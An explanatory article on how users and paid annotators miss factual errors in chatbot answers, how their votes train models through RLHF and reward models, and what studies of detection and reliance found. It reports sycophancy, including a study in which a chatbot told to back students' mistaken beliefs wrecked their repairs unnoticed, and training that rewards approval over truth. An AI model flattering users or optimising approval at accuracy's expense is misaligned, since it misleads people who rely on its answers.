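# Users who cannot detect errors in AI answers, and what their feedback teaches the models

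## How do people's judgements of chatbot answers become training data?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model, a program that learns to write by training on an enormous amount of text. Developers then refine the model, partly by asking people which of its answers they prefer and partly by recording what users click and type. This works well when people can tell a good answer from a bad one, but often they cannot, because people tend to ask about things they do not know. They may approve an answer that contains a factual error (a false statement, whether or not the reader notices it), or even choose it over a correct one, and that judgement can then help train the next model.

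In an invented example, Marta has more green beans than she can eat and asks a chatbot how to preserve them in jars. The chatbot shows her two answers side by side and prompts her to pick the better one. The first gives six tidy steps for packing the jars and keeping them in boiling water for three hours. The second explains in two sentences that she needs a pressure canner, because beans are low in acid and the spores that cause botulism survive boiling. The first answer is dangerously wrong, but Marta, who has never canned anything and does not own a pressure canner, picks it.

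### Detection, preference and reliance

Detection means noticing that an answer is wrong, as Marta might with the first answer. Researchers measure it by giving people answers whose errors the researchers already know, and asking them to mark each answer right or wrong or to point to the false statements. Her click is a preference vote, which records which of two answers to the same question she thinks is better. Researchers measure preference by counting these votes. If she goes home and boils the jars, she has relied on the answer. Researchers often measure reliance by asking people a question, showing them the chatbot's answer and asking again, then counting how many moved to a wrong answer.

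Each of these can happen without the others. Marta might suspect that boiling is not enough and still vote for the first answer because it reads like a proper recipe. She might vote for it and then ring an aunt who knows better. Or she might pick the second answer because she likes short ones, and so vote correctly without noticing the error. A developer therefore cannot tell from a tally of votes how many errors people caught.

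A rater is anyone whose judgement of an answer is recorded. Suppose a rater reads 20 answers, 12 correct and 8 wrong. She marks 3 of the 8 wrong answers as wrong and the other 5 as correct. Her detection rate, the share of wrong answers she notices, is 3 out of 8, or 37.5%. Her false approval rate, the share of wrong answers she judges correct, is 5 out of 8, or 62.5%. Many papers call this the false positive rate. The two rates add up to 100% here because she had to judge every answer correct or wrong. If she had a "not sure" option, any wrong answers she marked that way would count towards neither rate. Researchers can also calculate a detection rate for individual errors. If the 8 wrong answers contain 16 false statements in total and she points out 4, she has detected 25% of the errors.

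Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for either figure. Say the same rater also marks 2 of the 12 right answers as wrong. She has then judged 13 of the 20 answers correctly, or 65%, which sounds passable. A rater who approved everything unread would get 60% on this set and detect nothing. The better chatbots become, the worse this problem gets, because a larger share of the answers is right and blanket approval scores higher. (Blanket rejection has the opposite flaw. It gives a detection rate of 100%, which is why a careful study also reports how many right answers people rejected.)

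### How judgements reach the developer

The simplest signal is the thumbs up or thumbs down beneath an answer. It takes a second to give, and the user rates one answer without comparing it to another. A thumbs down may mean that the answer was false or too long, or that the user disliked its tone.

Votes between two answers are more structured. Users can cast them inside a chatbot, as in Marta's case, or on public sites built for the purpose. The largest of these sites is Arena, an independent platform. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*, millions of users rank models there through blind comparisons, voting without knowing which model wrote which answer.

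Users also complain about errors, sometimes in the conversation itself, by typing that a date is wrong or that a cited article does not exist. Developers can use these complaints to test a model as well as to train one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model's release in September, describes a test built from ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. OpenAI checked whether the new model made any error in its reply and whether it repeated the flagged one. GPT-6 Astra did substantially better on both measures than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the test includes only conversations in which a user noticed an error, or thought they had, so it leaves out those in which a false answer satisfied the user.

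User feedback, such as thumbs, votes and complaints, comes from people using the product for their own purposes. Annotator feedback comes from people a company recruits and pays to judge answers according to instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, mentions workers the company engages through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". An annotator can have written guidelines, paid time and permission to look things up. Marta has none of these, but she knows what she wanted to find out, and she may learn later whether the beans kept. Both she and the annotator may know nothing about canning.

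### From comparisons to a trained chatbot

The standard method for training on such comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people would probably rate highly. First, the chatbot writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. The developer then stores the prompt with the chosen and rejected answers. Marta's click would add one such record.

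Next, the developer fits a reward model, a model that learns from these records to predict how highly people would rate an answer. It is usually a language model that the developer has altered to put out a single number, a score, in place of text. To connect scores with choices, the developer needs a rule for how often people will prefer an answer with a higher score. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has score s(A) and answer B has score s(B), then

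P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. It is one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as the gap grows. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula.

Elo ratings, which chess players have long used and which leaderboards of chatbots have borrowed, have the same form on a different scale:

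P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(E(A) − E(B)) / 400))

Here E(A) and E(B) are the two ratings. For a gap of 100 points, dividing by 400 gives 0.25, and 10 to the power of −0.25 is about 0.56, so the probability is 1 / 1.56, or 64%. One Bradley–Terry unit equals about 174 Elo points, so this gap is about 0.58 units. Neither formula has a term for whether an answer is true, so if 64 of every 100 people in Marta's position chose the boiling-water answer, the best-fitting scores would place it 100 Elo points above the correct one.

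A leaderboard gives one rating to each chatbot as a whole. A reward model computes a score from the text of each answer, so it can also score answers that nobody has rated, and the last step of RLHF depends on this. The chatbot writes new answers to a large number of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The developer usually subtracts a penalty for drifting too far from the model as it was before this stage:

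objective = score − β × (distance from the starting model)

The number β sets how heavy the penalty is. Developers use the penalty because the reward model was trained on a limited range of answers, and its scores become unreliable on text unlike anything the raters saw. Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the stored comparisons, commonly with a calculation that uses the same Bradley–Terry formula.

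No rater reads the answers in that last step, but whatever the raters tended to approve earlier, including errors they missed, now shapes the chatbot's answers to questions they never saw. In Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the company Scaled Cognition, says that developers optimise for things like user satisfaction and helpfulness, and that none of these is the same as truth. That is fair, but human approval is only one source of reward. In mathematics and programming, a developer can often have a computer check the result, and a proof or program that fails gets no reward, even if a reader likes it. Advice about beans or an election can rarely be checked this way.

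### How often chatbots were wrong in 2026

All of this matters mainly because chatbots still make factual errors, although the rate depends heavily on the questions and on what the testers count as an error.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests recall of facts in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and drops questions that had become too easy. The net score is in effect the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so declining to answer neither raises nor lowers it. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in the autumn ranking, 68%, and a net score of 46, which implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54.

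The same benchmark's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread because it divides the number of wrong answers by the number of responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals, instead of by all responses. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of 11%, combined with its net score, means that it got roughly 59% of questions right and 5% wrong, and left about a third incomplete or unanswered. Claude Fable 5.1 therefore gave more correct answers but also more wrong ones. Most of the points missing from Gemini's score of 54 come from questions it did not fully answer, and admitting ignorance does not deceive anyone, although Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) took the score as a sign that even the best models are far from consistently reliable. How readily a model abstains also changes between versions. On factual questions without access to sources, Anthropic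 found that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers.

Chatbots make a different kind of error when they cite sources. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a test from researchers in Switzerland and Germany with 950 opening questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, each with two follow-ups. It counts an error if a cited source does not exist or does not support the claim. The best system in the test, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, failed in about 30% of cases. Newer models have since replaced it, so the total is now less useful than the breakdown by type of error. On the research questions, web search cut this model's faulty references to 7%, while unsupported claims remained at 29.5%. Readers can catch an invented reference by trying to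 open it, but they have to read the source to find out whether it supports the claim.

Elections drew the most testing of everyday questions in 2026, and the results vary. Demos, a British think tank, put 75 questions about Scotland's election to five AI services. Digital Trends' *Yet another study says AI is bad for elections* reported that Demos found factual errors in 34.1% of the responses and in 46.2% of ChatGPT's, including wrong election dates and candidates who did not exist. The company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about news topics. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that nearly 36% of the election answers had at least one factual error, and The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) put the figure for xAI's Grok at nearly 52%. Forum AI also reported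 a 90% failure rate on election questions, but that figure counts bias and choice of sources as well as factual errors.

At the other extreme, the American group States United found no verifiable factual errors in the answers that ChatGPT and Google's AI gave in winter 2026. But ChatGPT left candidates out of its lists in nearly 90% of queries about races for governor. The group evidently did not count an incomplete list as an error, though a voter might. These studies used different questions at different times, so an average of their error rates would mean very little.

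The most useful of the election studies separates errors by their possible effect on the reader. The consultancy Dewey Square Group ran it for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, and NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported the results on November 2. Of all the answers seven chatbots gave in October, 5.1% contained a clear factual error, and 10.9% contained either a clear error or a misleading claim. Of the answers about the practicalities of voting, 13.9% were inaccurate or out of date, and 5.9% had an error that could lead someone to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step.

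Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers ran part of the test through the interface for programmers. The nonprofit said it had compared this with the ordinary web version and found similar results. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. In one case NPR saw, Claude gave a voter in Michigan's 4th congressional district deadlines for online and mail registration that were later than the real ones. A voter who has to ask for the deadline has no obvious way to tell that the date is wrong, and might find out only after the real deadline has passed.

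## How often do people notice errors in chatbot answers?

Most researchers who have studied how often people notice errors in chatbot answers planted the errors themselves, so they knew where each one was. The share people caught ranged from about 15% of the errors in a study of statistics learners to about 58% of the wrong answers in a survey on medical advice. Much of that range comes from differences in what the researchers asked people to do.

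### Learning from a chatbot that makes mistakes

For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues built a chatbot that taught introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics people were studying. The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems on a site much like an online course. They could ask the chatbot for help, consult an online textbook or use search engines. Every chatbot answer had a button for reporting problems, and the researchers offered a small bonus to encourage people to use it.

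Learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot's error, according to *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), Stevens Institute of Technology's own account of the study. Those who met errors got 25 to 30% of the practice problems right, while a comparison group whose chatbot made no planted errors got 60 to 66% right on the same problems. The researchers describe the setting as quasi-experimental, which usually means that learners were not randomly assigned to groups. Some of the gap may therefore come from differences between the learners, though those differences would have to be very large to explain all of it.

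The 15% is best read as a minimum, because a learner could notice an error, check the textbook and carry on without pressing the button. But if many had done that, their scores should not have fallen much, and they fell by more than half. The university's account does not include how often learners mistakenly reported correct answers.

People who had used chatbots less, and people whose first language was not English, were less likely to report errors. The errors lowered scores most among women and among learners who knew less statistics to begin with, so the people who reported the fewest errors were not necessarily those whose scores fell furthest.

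### Taking wrong advice

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured what people did with a chatbot's answers to questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each question has a wrong answer that comes to mind almost at once. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

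In the first experiment, 359 people in a university laboratory answered seven questions of this kind. Of them, 121 worked alone and 238 could open a chatbot on the screen. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each question, with a short explanation. People who opened it took its advice 92.7% of the time when the advice was right and 79.8% when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting the chatbot's answer with little or no scrutiny.

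The 79.8% figure covers only the questions on which people opened the chatbot. They opened it on 52.8% of the questions where its advice was wrong, so they followed wrong advice on about 42% of those questions (79.8% of 52.8%).

Many of the people who followed the wrong advice would have been wrong anyway, because the planted answer was the mistake people tend to make without a chatbot. People working alone got 45.8% of questions right. When they could consult a chatbot that gave wrong advice, the figure fell to 31.5%, a drop of 14.3 percentage points. If the chatbot had no effect when people left it closed, the whole drop came from the 52.8% of questions on which they opened it, and accuracy on those questions fell by about 27 points. So for every 100 times people opened the chatbot and got wrong advice, they followed it about 80 times, but they lost a right answer because of it only about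 27 times.

People with the chatbot did slightly better overall than those working alone. Correct advice raised accuracy to 71.0%, and since the advice was correct about half the time, people with the chatbot averaged about 51%. If they had kept behaving the same way, the chatbot would have had to be wrong on nearly two-thirds of questions before it did more harm than good. Taking a chatbot's advice is not foolish in itself, but developers should worry that people took it only slightly less often when it was wrong.

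Shaw and Nave then tried to change how often people followed wrong advice. A limit of 30 seconds per question made almost no difference, with people following wrong advice 72.3% of the time under the limit and 74.6% without it. Payment and feedback helped more, though most ordinary chatbot users get neither. In the third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned straight after each question whether they had got it right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, against 20.0% for the others. The researchers introduced the payment and the feedback together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

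The third experiment also came close to measuring directly whether people noticed errors. People rated their confidence after every answer, and on average they were about as confident when the chatbot's advice was wrong as when it was right. If many of them had suspected the advice was wrong but followed it anyway, their confidence should have been lower.

### Answers that nobody could check by thinking

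Someone who doubts the chatbot's price for the ball can redo the sum. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) chose questions that cannot be checked this way. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Those who did not remember the film could only guess, trust the chatbot or admit that they did not know, and they could decline to answer at any point.

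The researchers picked these details because text on the internet seldom mentions them, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of the questions wrong. They also tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. The experiments therefore show what people do when a chatbot is wrong but don't measure how often chatbots are wrong.

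In the first experiment, people without the chatbot declined to answer 36% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6% of the time. When the experiment was repeated with pre-recorded wrong answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. The three later experiments also measured accuracy. Where no money was at stake, people without the chatbot got 27.5% of the questions right and people with it got 9.2%. People with the chatbot answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have accepted its wrong answers to questions they would have answered correctly on their own. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average was 29.6 out of 100 without the chatbot and 75.9 with it, again with no money at stake.

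In the last experiment, the advice appeared on the screen whether or not people asked for it, like the AI summary above search results. With no advice and no money at stake, people declined to answer 35% of the time, were right 27% of the time and were wrong 38% of the time. With advice, they declined 1% of the time and were right 7% of the time, so about 92% of their responses were wrong.

To test whether these people believed the answers or just typed them in because there was no penalty for a wrong answer, the researchers paid some participants 10 cents for a right answer, took away 10 cents for a wrong one and left the total unchanged for "I don't know". Anyone who thought the chatbot was probably wrong, and had no better idea, would do best to decline. In the fourth experiment, which reminded people of these rules at every question, participants without the chatbot declined 41% of the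 time and got 27% right, for an average loss of about 3 cents over the six questions. Participants with the chatbot declined only 8% of the time and got 16% right, for an average loss of about 36 cents. Ten cents is a weak incentive to think harder, but the result fits better with participants believing the chatbot's answers than with their noticing the errors.

The money made a small difference. Participants with money at stake consulted the chatbot less often and answered more questions correctly than chatbot users with nothing at stake. The researchers did not record whether the people who rejected the advice had looked the answer up elsewhere.

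*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tracked whether people checked a chatbot's answers. In the study, 199 people answered six factual multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer. Three of the chatbot's answers were deliberately wrong. For example, one question asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The chatbot's answer was the *Anopheles* mosquito, which is a genus, and the right answer was a tigress from Champawat. Participants could search the web or ask another chatbot, and a browser extension recorded the sites they visited. People still accepted wrong answers even though they could check them. Some participants checked every answer and others checked none, so an average rate of checking would describe few of them well. Those who consulted another AI tended to be more accurate, while those who used ordinary web search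 did not.

### A chatbot that agrees too readily

A chatbot can also mislead people by agreeing with their mistakes. This is a form of sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) tested whether beginners would notice it. They asked 24 undergraduates to repair two faulty programs for training machine learning models, using a different chatbot for each program. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1, but one had instructions to support whatever the student believed about the problem. If a student blamed the wrong part of the program, this chatbot would usually agree and help to "fix" it. The other had no such instructions and tended to correct mistaken ideas.

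The researchers scored each repaired program on a scale where 0% meant no better than the original and 100% meant as good as a version with all the planted faults fixed. Students averaged 49.3% with the correcting chatbot and 4.8% with the sycophantic one, which was not reliably different from no improvement. Yet they rated the two about equally helpful and reliable. When the researchers asked afterwards whether the chatbots had differed, 7 of the 24 students described something like sycophancy, 5 mentioned other differences, such as tone or formatting, and 12 noticed no difference.

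Bo and colleagues combine the last two groups to say that 71% failed to notice the sycophancy. That count is reasonable, but it doesn't measure how often students missed factual errors. The students had to recognise a habit from 10 to 15 minutes with each chatbot, and nobody had told them to look for one. They did notice some difference in the results, since on average they thought the program they repaired with the correcting chatbot had improved more. At least one student sensed a difference but wrongly blamed the poorer result on having asked the sycophantic chatbot uninformed questions. Because there were only 24 students and their results varied enormously, the exact percentages matter less than how similar the ratings were despite such a large difference in results.

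### Readers who only had to judge

People who are studying or repairing a program have more to think about than whether an answer is good. A simpler test is to show people an answer and ask them to judge it.

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) used questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a site where doctors reply. *NEJM AI* published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. The researchers had GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, answer 150 of the questions, and four physicians graded the answers. Any errors were GPT-3's own, not inserted by the researchers. One patient had asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. The doctor on the site said no and explained that the usual treatment is a drainage tube, while GPT-3 said the surgery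 might help but was not guaranteed to. A reader with no medical knowledge could easily mistake GPT-3's answer for the more careful one.

In the second of three experiments, 96 lay readers each judged ten answers without knowing who had written them. They called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, compared with 87% of the low-accuracy AI answers and 81% of the doctors' answers. On average, they said they would be about as likely to follow the low-accuracy answers as the others, though they were only imagining themselves as the patient.

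Some of the "low accuracy" answers that readers approved may have been acceptable, so the 87% is not strictly a false approval rate. Physicians rated each answer's accuracy as yes, maybe or no, and an answer with one yes and three maybes went into the low-accuracy group. The grading may also have been harsh, because these physicians knew that a machine had written the answers. Six other physicians, who graded the AI's and the doctors' answers without being told which were which, rated the two about equally accurate, whereas physicians who knew the source marked the AI's answers down.

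Lay readers did much better in a more recent survey. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 short pieces of chatbot advice, five of them inaccurate, on chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and fever in children. Readers rated how far they agreed that each piece was accurate. They rated the inaccurate pieces as inaccurate 58% of the time, as accurate 23% of the time and neutrally otherwise. They wrongly rejected only 14% of the accurate advice, so they were not simply suspicious of everything.

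How often readers noticed the bad advice depended heavily on the medical complaint. About 77% noticed it for heartburn, but only 42% did for chest pain, where a mistake could be far more dangerous.

Inaccurate advice was probably easier to spot in the survey than it would be at home. The researchers had asked an AI tool to write deliberately inaccurate advice, which may have produced cruder mistakes than those in ordinary chatbot answers. The 15 pieces of advice also came in a fixed order. By the survey's numbering, the inaccurate piece was always the second of three about the same complaint, so readers had usually just seen a sound answer to compare it with. The researchers, not clinicians, decided which advice was accurate.

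### Why the percentages cannot be averaged

Three of these studies recorded how people treated right answers as well as wrong ones. If people approved every answer, the figure would be the same for both, so the difference between the two figures is a rough measure of how well people told right answers from wrong ones.

| Study | What people did | Better answers | Worse answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
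| Shekar and colleagues | Called the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 8 points |
| Shaw and Nave | Followed the advice after opening the chatbot | 92.7% | 79.8% | 13 points |
| Denecke and Gabarron | Agreed that the advice was accurate | 75% | 23% | 52 points |

In all three studies, people favoured the better answers, so their judgements carried some information about accuracy. The amount varied more than sixfold, and an average of 8, 13 and 52 would not describe any of the studies.

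One reason is that some of the studies in this section measured reliance and others measured detection. People in the film experiments without money could use an answer they doubted without penalty, while Shekar's readers could not act on an answer because the medical problems were not theirs. The people counted as following wrong advice also include some who had already reached the same wrong answer on their own. The 20.2% left after subtracting Shaw and Nave's 79.8% from 100% is therefore not a detection rate, and it is not comparable to the 15% from the statistics course.

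Planted errors also differ from natural ones in how easy they are to catch. Some are probably easier, such as deliberately wrong advice written by an AI tool, or a statistics mistake that a textbook on the same screen contradicts. Others are harder, such as the wrong answers Shaw and Nave used, which psychologists already knew to be tempting, and the details Marcoccia and colleagues used, which hardly anyone writes down.

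The error rate matters too. The advice was wrong about half the time in Shaw and Nave's experiments and almost always in the film experiments, but only 5.1% of answers in the election test that NPR reported contained a clear factual error. When errors are that rare, people might become less watchful, or they might notice an error more easily because it is unusual. Marcoccia and colleagues say they did not test advice that is usually right.

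There is less evidence on naturally occurring errors than on planted ones, but it does not suggest that people catch most of them. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) includes a small check of real conversations, in which 9 of 12 responses with factual claims contained an error. Most of the false statements were plausible, such as a slightly wrong number, and users were not always aware of them. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had annotators look for factual errors in long chatbot answers to medical questions, then had medical experts and fact-checkers review what the annotators and an AI system had flagged. The annotators frequently missed errors that the reviewers confirmed. The AI system found additional errors but missed some that the annotators had caught.

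A detection rate based on natural errors can be wrong if researchers haven't found every error. Suppose they know of 10 errors in a set of answers and a reader finds 6 of them, a rate of 60%. If a second check finds 5 more errors that the reader also missed, the rate falls to 40%, although the reader has done nothing differently. Planting errors largely avoids this problem because researchers know every error they planted, though they may still miss errors the chatbot made on its own.

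## Why do people miss the errors?

People miss errors in chatbot answers for three main reasons. Some don't know enough about the subject to see that a claim is false. Some could check, but the answer doesn't seem worth the time. And many judge an answer by how it reads. These causes reinforce one another, because a reader who knows little must either check the answer or judge it by how it reads, and checking takes longer.

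### Not knowing enough

A reader needs something to compare a statement with to notice that it is false. That could be a fact she remembers, another sentence in the answer that contradicts it, or a result she can see, such as a program that crashes. Marta has none of these for her green beans. The boiling-water recipe doesn't contradict itself, she has never heard that botulism spores survive boiling, and the jars will look fine when she lifts them out of the pot.

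Nor is it bad luck that the question came from someone like her. A person who had canned beans for years would not have asked it. On questions of fact, the people who most need an answer are usually the ones least able to grade it. (Other tasks are different. Someone who asks a chatbot to shorten an email knows better than anyone what the email should say.)

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much such readers can add to a model's answer. The researchers showed 301 Americans 40 questions each, with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. About 200 of them had multiple-choice exam questions and also picked their own answer. The models, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, are now old, and the researchers chose questions that the models got right only about half the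 time.

Participants did no better than the models. GPT-3.5 got 52% of its questions right and its readers got 51%, while PaLM 2 got 47% and its readers 45%. Participants picked the model's answer in 82% of cases. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right 39% of the time.

Those figures imply that readers rejected about 22% of the wrong answers and 14% of the right ones, so their suspicions were slightly better than random. But suspecting an answer did not help them identify which of the other options was correct, so they gained nothing by it.

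### When searching does not help

A reader who lacks the knowledge can try to look it up. GPQA gives one measure of how much that helps. It is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote to be "Google-proof". *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the published results. Highly skilled people from outside the field, with free use of the web, spent an average of more than 30 minutes per question and got 34% right. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so someone who knew about 12% of the answers and guessed the rest would also get 34%. People who had a PhD in the field, or were working towards one, got 65%, or 74% excluding questions they later identified as flawed.

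The searchers only had to pick the right answer from the four on the page, much like someone choosing between several chatbot answers. A search engine will find documents about an unfamiliar chemical reaction, but deciding which of them applies takes much of the training that the searcher lacks.

The 34% may not apply to everyday questions. GPQA's questions were designed to be hard to look up, whereas Marta could settle hers in a few minutes by reading official guidance on canning. The figure also comes from the full set of questions. GPQA Diamond, the 198-question subset on which developers usually test their models, includes only questions that most of the non-experts got wrong, so they would necessarily score low on it.

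Searching also takes a long time when it fails. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a test of web-browsing AI on Korean subjects, had people try to answer 60 questions whose answers are hard to find, using ordinary search engines and taking up to 30 minutes for each. They got 9 right and 7 wrong, and spent a total of 22 hours on the other 44 before running out of time. GPT-5.5 answered 26 of the same questions correctly.

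The trial measured how well people could find answers, which is often harder than checking them. Someone with the right web page open might have confirmed an answer in a minute. But the people in the trial knew about most of their failures because they had found no answer. Someone who asks a chatbot the same question may get a finished answer with no sign that the search behind it went wrong.

Researching an answer online can even make matters worse. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people long answers from GPT-4 and let them check the claims online. The participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. Afterwards they were more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones. One group also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to check its claims, but this didn't help overall.

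The likely reason, which the researchers name in their title, is that people tend to favour information that fits what they already believe. A reader who starts from the chatbot's answer will probably search using the chatbot's words and stop at the first page that seems to agree. That would also fit Yazan and colleagues' finding that participants were no more accurate when they used ordinary web search.

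### When people do not check

Readers can catch many errors themselves. A voter can compare a chatbot's registration deadline with the one on the state's website, and opening a link under an answer takes one click. How often people check depends on the setting. In a Penn State experiment with 477 people and a fake health assistant, half of those who were free to choose whether to check its claims did so, according to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots can mislead you*. The rate at home is probably lower, because the researchers provided a way to check on the screen and some of the false claims were as implausible as ginger outperforming chemotherapy.

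Leaving an answer unchecked is often reasonable. Suppose a check takes five minutes and always works. In the election test that NPR reported, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error, so a reader who checked every answer would spend about 98 minutes for each error she found. If only 1% of answers were wrong, she would spend more than eight hours per error. She might spend that long if her vote depended on the answer, but probably not if she were just curious about who won a past election.

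Users have even less reason to check an answer for the sake of a chatbot's preference vote. Checking might save Marta from eating bad beans, but she gets nothing extra for voting correctly. A careful vote benefits the developer and later users.

Paid annotators have a reason to check answers, but seldom have much time. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, told their annotators to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia. The job paid 60 pence for each pair of answers, and median pay across the experiments was more than £13 an hour. If that rate held for this task, a typical annotator spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error and giving each an overall score. The people who searched for GPQA answers spent more than ten times as long on a single question.

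People who cannot check an answer need different help from people who could but don't bother. Better pay, more time or a source placed beside the claim may be enough for those who could check. The GPQA searchers had time and full access to the web and still mostly failed, so questions like theirs need a specialist or some other test of the answer.

In experiments on advice-taking, payment and feedback roughly doubled how often Shaw and Nave's participants rejected wrong advice on puzzles that anyone can recheck with pencil and paper. Payment made only a small difference when Marcoccia and colleagues asked about details in films, which nobody can work out by thinking harder.

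Readers usually have to suspect that something is wrong before they check an answer. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors*, distinguish this suspicion from verification and reliance, and point out that researchers often confuse the three. A reader who opens no sources may have dismissed her doubts, or may never have had any. If she never had any, a more convenient link would change little, because the answer gave her no reason to click on it.

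### Judging by how an answer reads

Readers often rely on surface cues to decide whether to doubt an answer. These are features they can judge without knowing the subject, such as fluency, length, confidence, formatting or the number of citations. Such cues are somewhat useful with people, since someone who hesitates and gives vague answers often knows less. They are less useful with a language model, which can write equally polished prose whether its facts are right or wrong.

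Hosking and colleagues tested this by changing the tone of answers. They had several language models write how-to guides, product descriptions and news summaries, with a hidden instruction before each request. One instruction was to be cautious and uncertain, as if the model did not know the topic. Another was to be authoritative and persuasive, as if it knew the topic very well. Two more were to use simple or complex language.

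Annotators marked whether each answer contained various kinds of error, without seeing the instructions. A separate group rated how assertive and complex the answers were, and their ratings confirmed that the instructions had worked. Because a change of tone might also change how many mistakes a model makes, the researchers checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. The table shows the share of answers that the annotators and the researchers each judged to contain a factual error, excluding answers in which the model refused the request.

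| Style of answer | Annotators reported | Researchers found | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 16 points |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 5 points |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 22 points |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20 points |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 14 points |

The annotators judged the assertive answers to be the most accurate of the five kinds and the cautious ones the least. But the researchers found that the cautious answers were the most accurate, and that the assertive ones contained factual errors about twice as often.

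Even if every error the annotators reported was real, they caught at most about 57% of the faulty cautious answers, 21% of the faulty ordinary ones and 9% of the faulty assertive ones. These percentages are rough because the researchers checked only a sample and had a hypothesis of their own to test. The instructions also affected length as well as tone. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. This helps explain why they contained fewer errors, but not why annotators reported more errors in them than in the ordinary answers.

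Annotators also seemed to infer factual errors from their general impression of an answer. In an earlier experiment, the researchers slipped in some answers that a model had written for a different request. These answers were off topic but no less true, and the researchers had told annotators to judge facts regardless of the request. Annotators still reported more factual errors in them. The researchers suspect that people form an opinion of the whole answer first and then mark its details to match.

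The same experiment measured how much factual errors affected an answer's overall score. One group of annotators marked 900 answers for ten kinds of error. Another group scored the same answers from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misstating information from the request lowered it far less.

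The people who gave the scores were not the people who marked the errors. The scorers may have noticed a false statement and forgiven it, or never noticed it at all. The regression doesn't show which, so we can't conclude from it that people don't care much about facts. The annotators who had looked for errors also gave overall scores, and theirs were more closely related to the errors, which suggests that inattention played a part. But the relationship is bound to be somewhat closer when the same person gives both judgements, since people like to be consistent.

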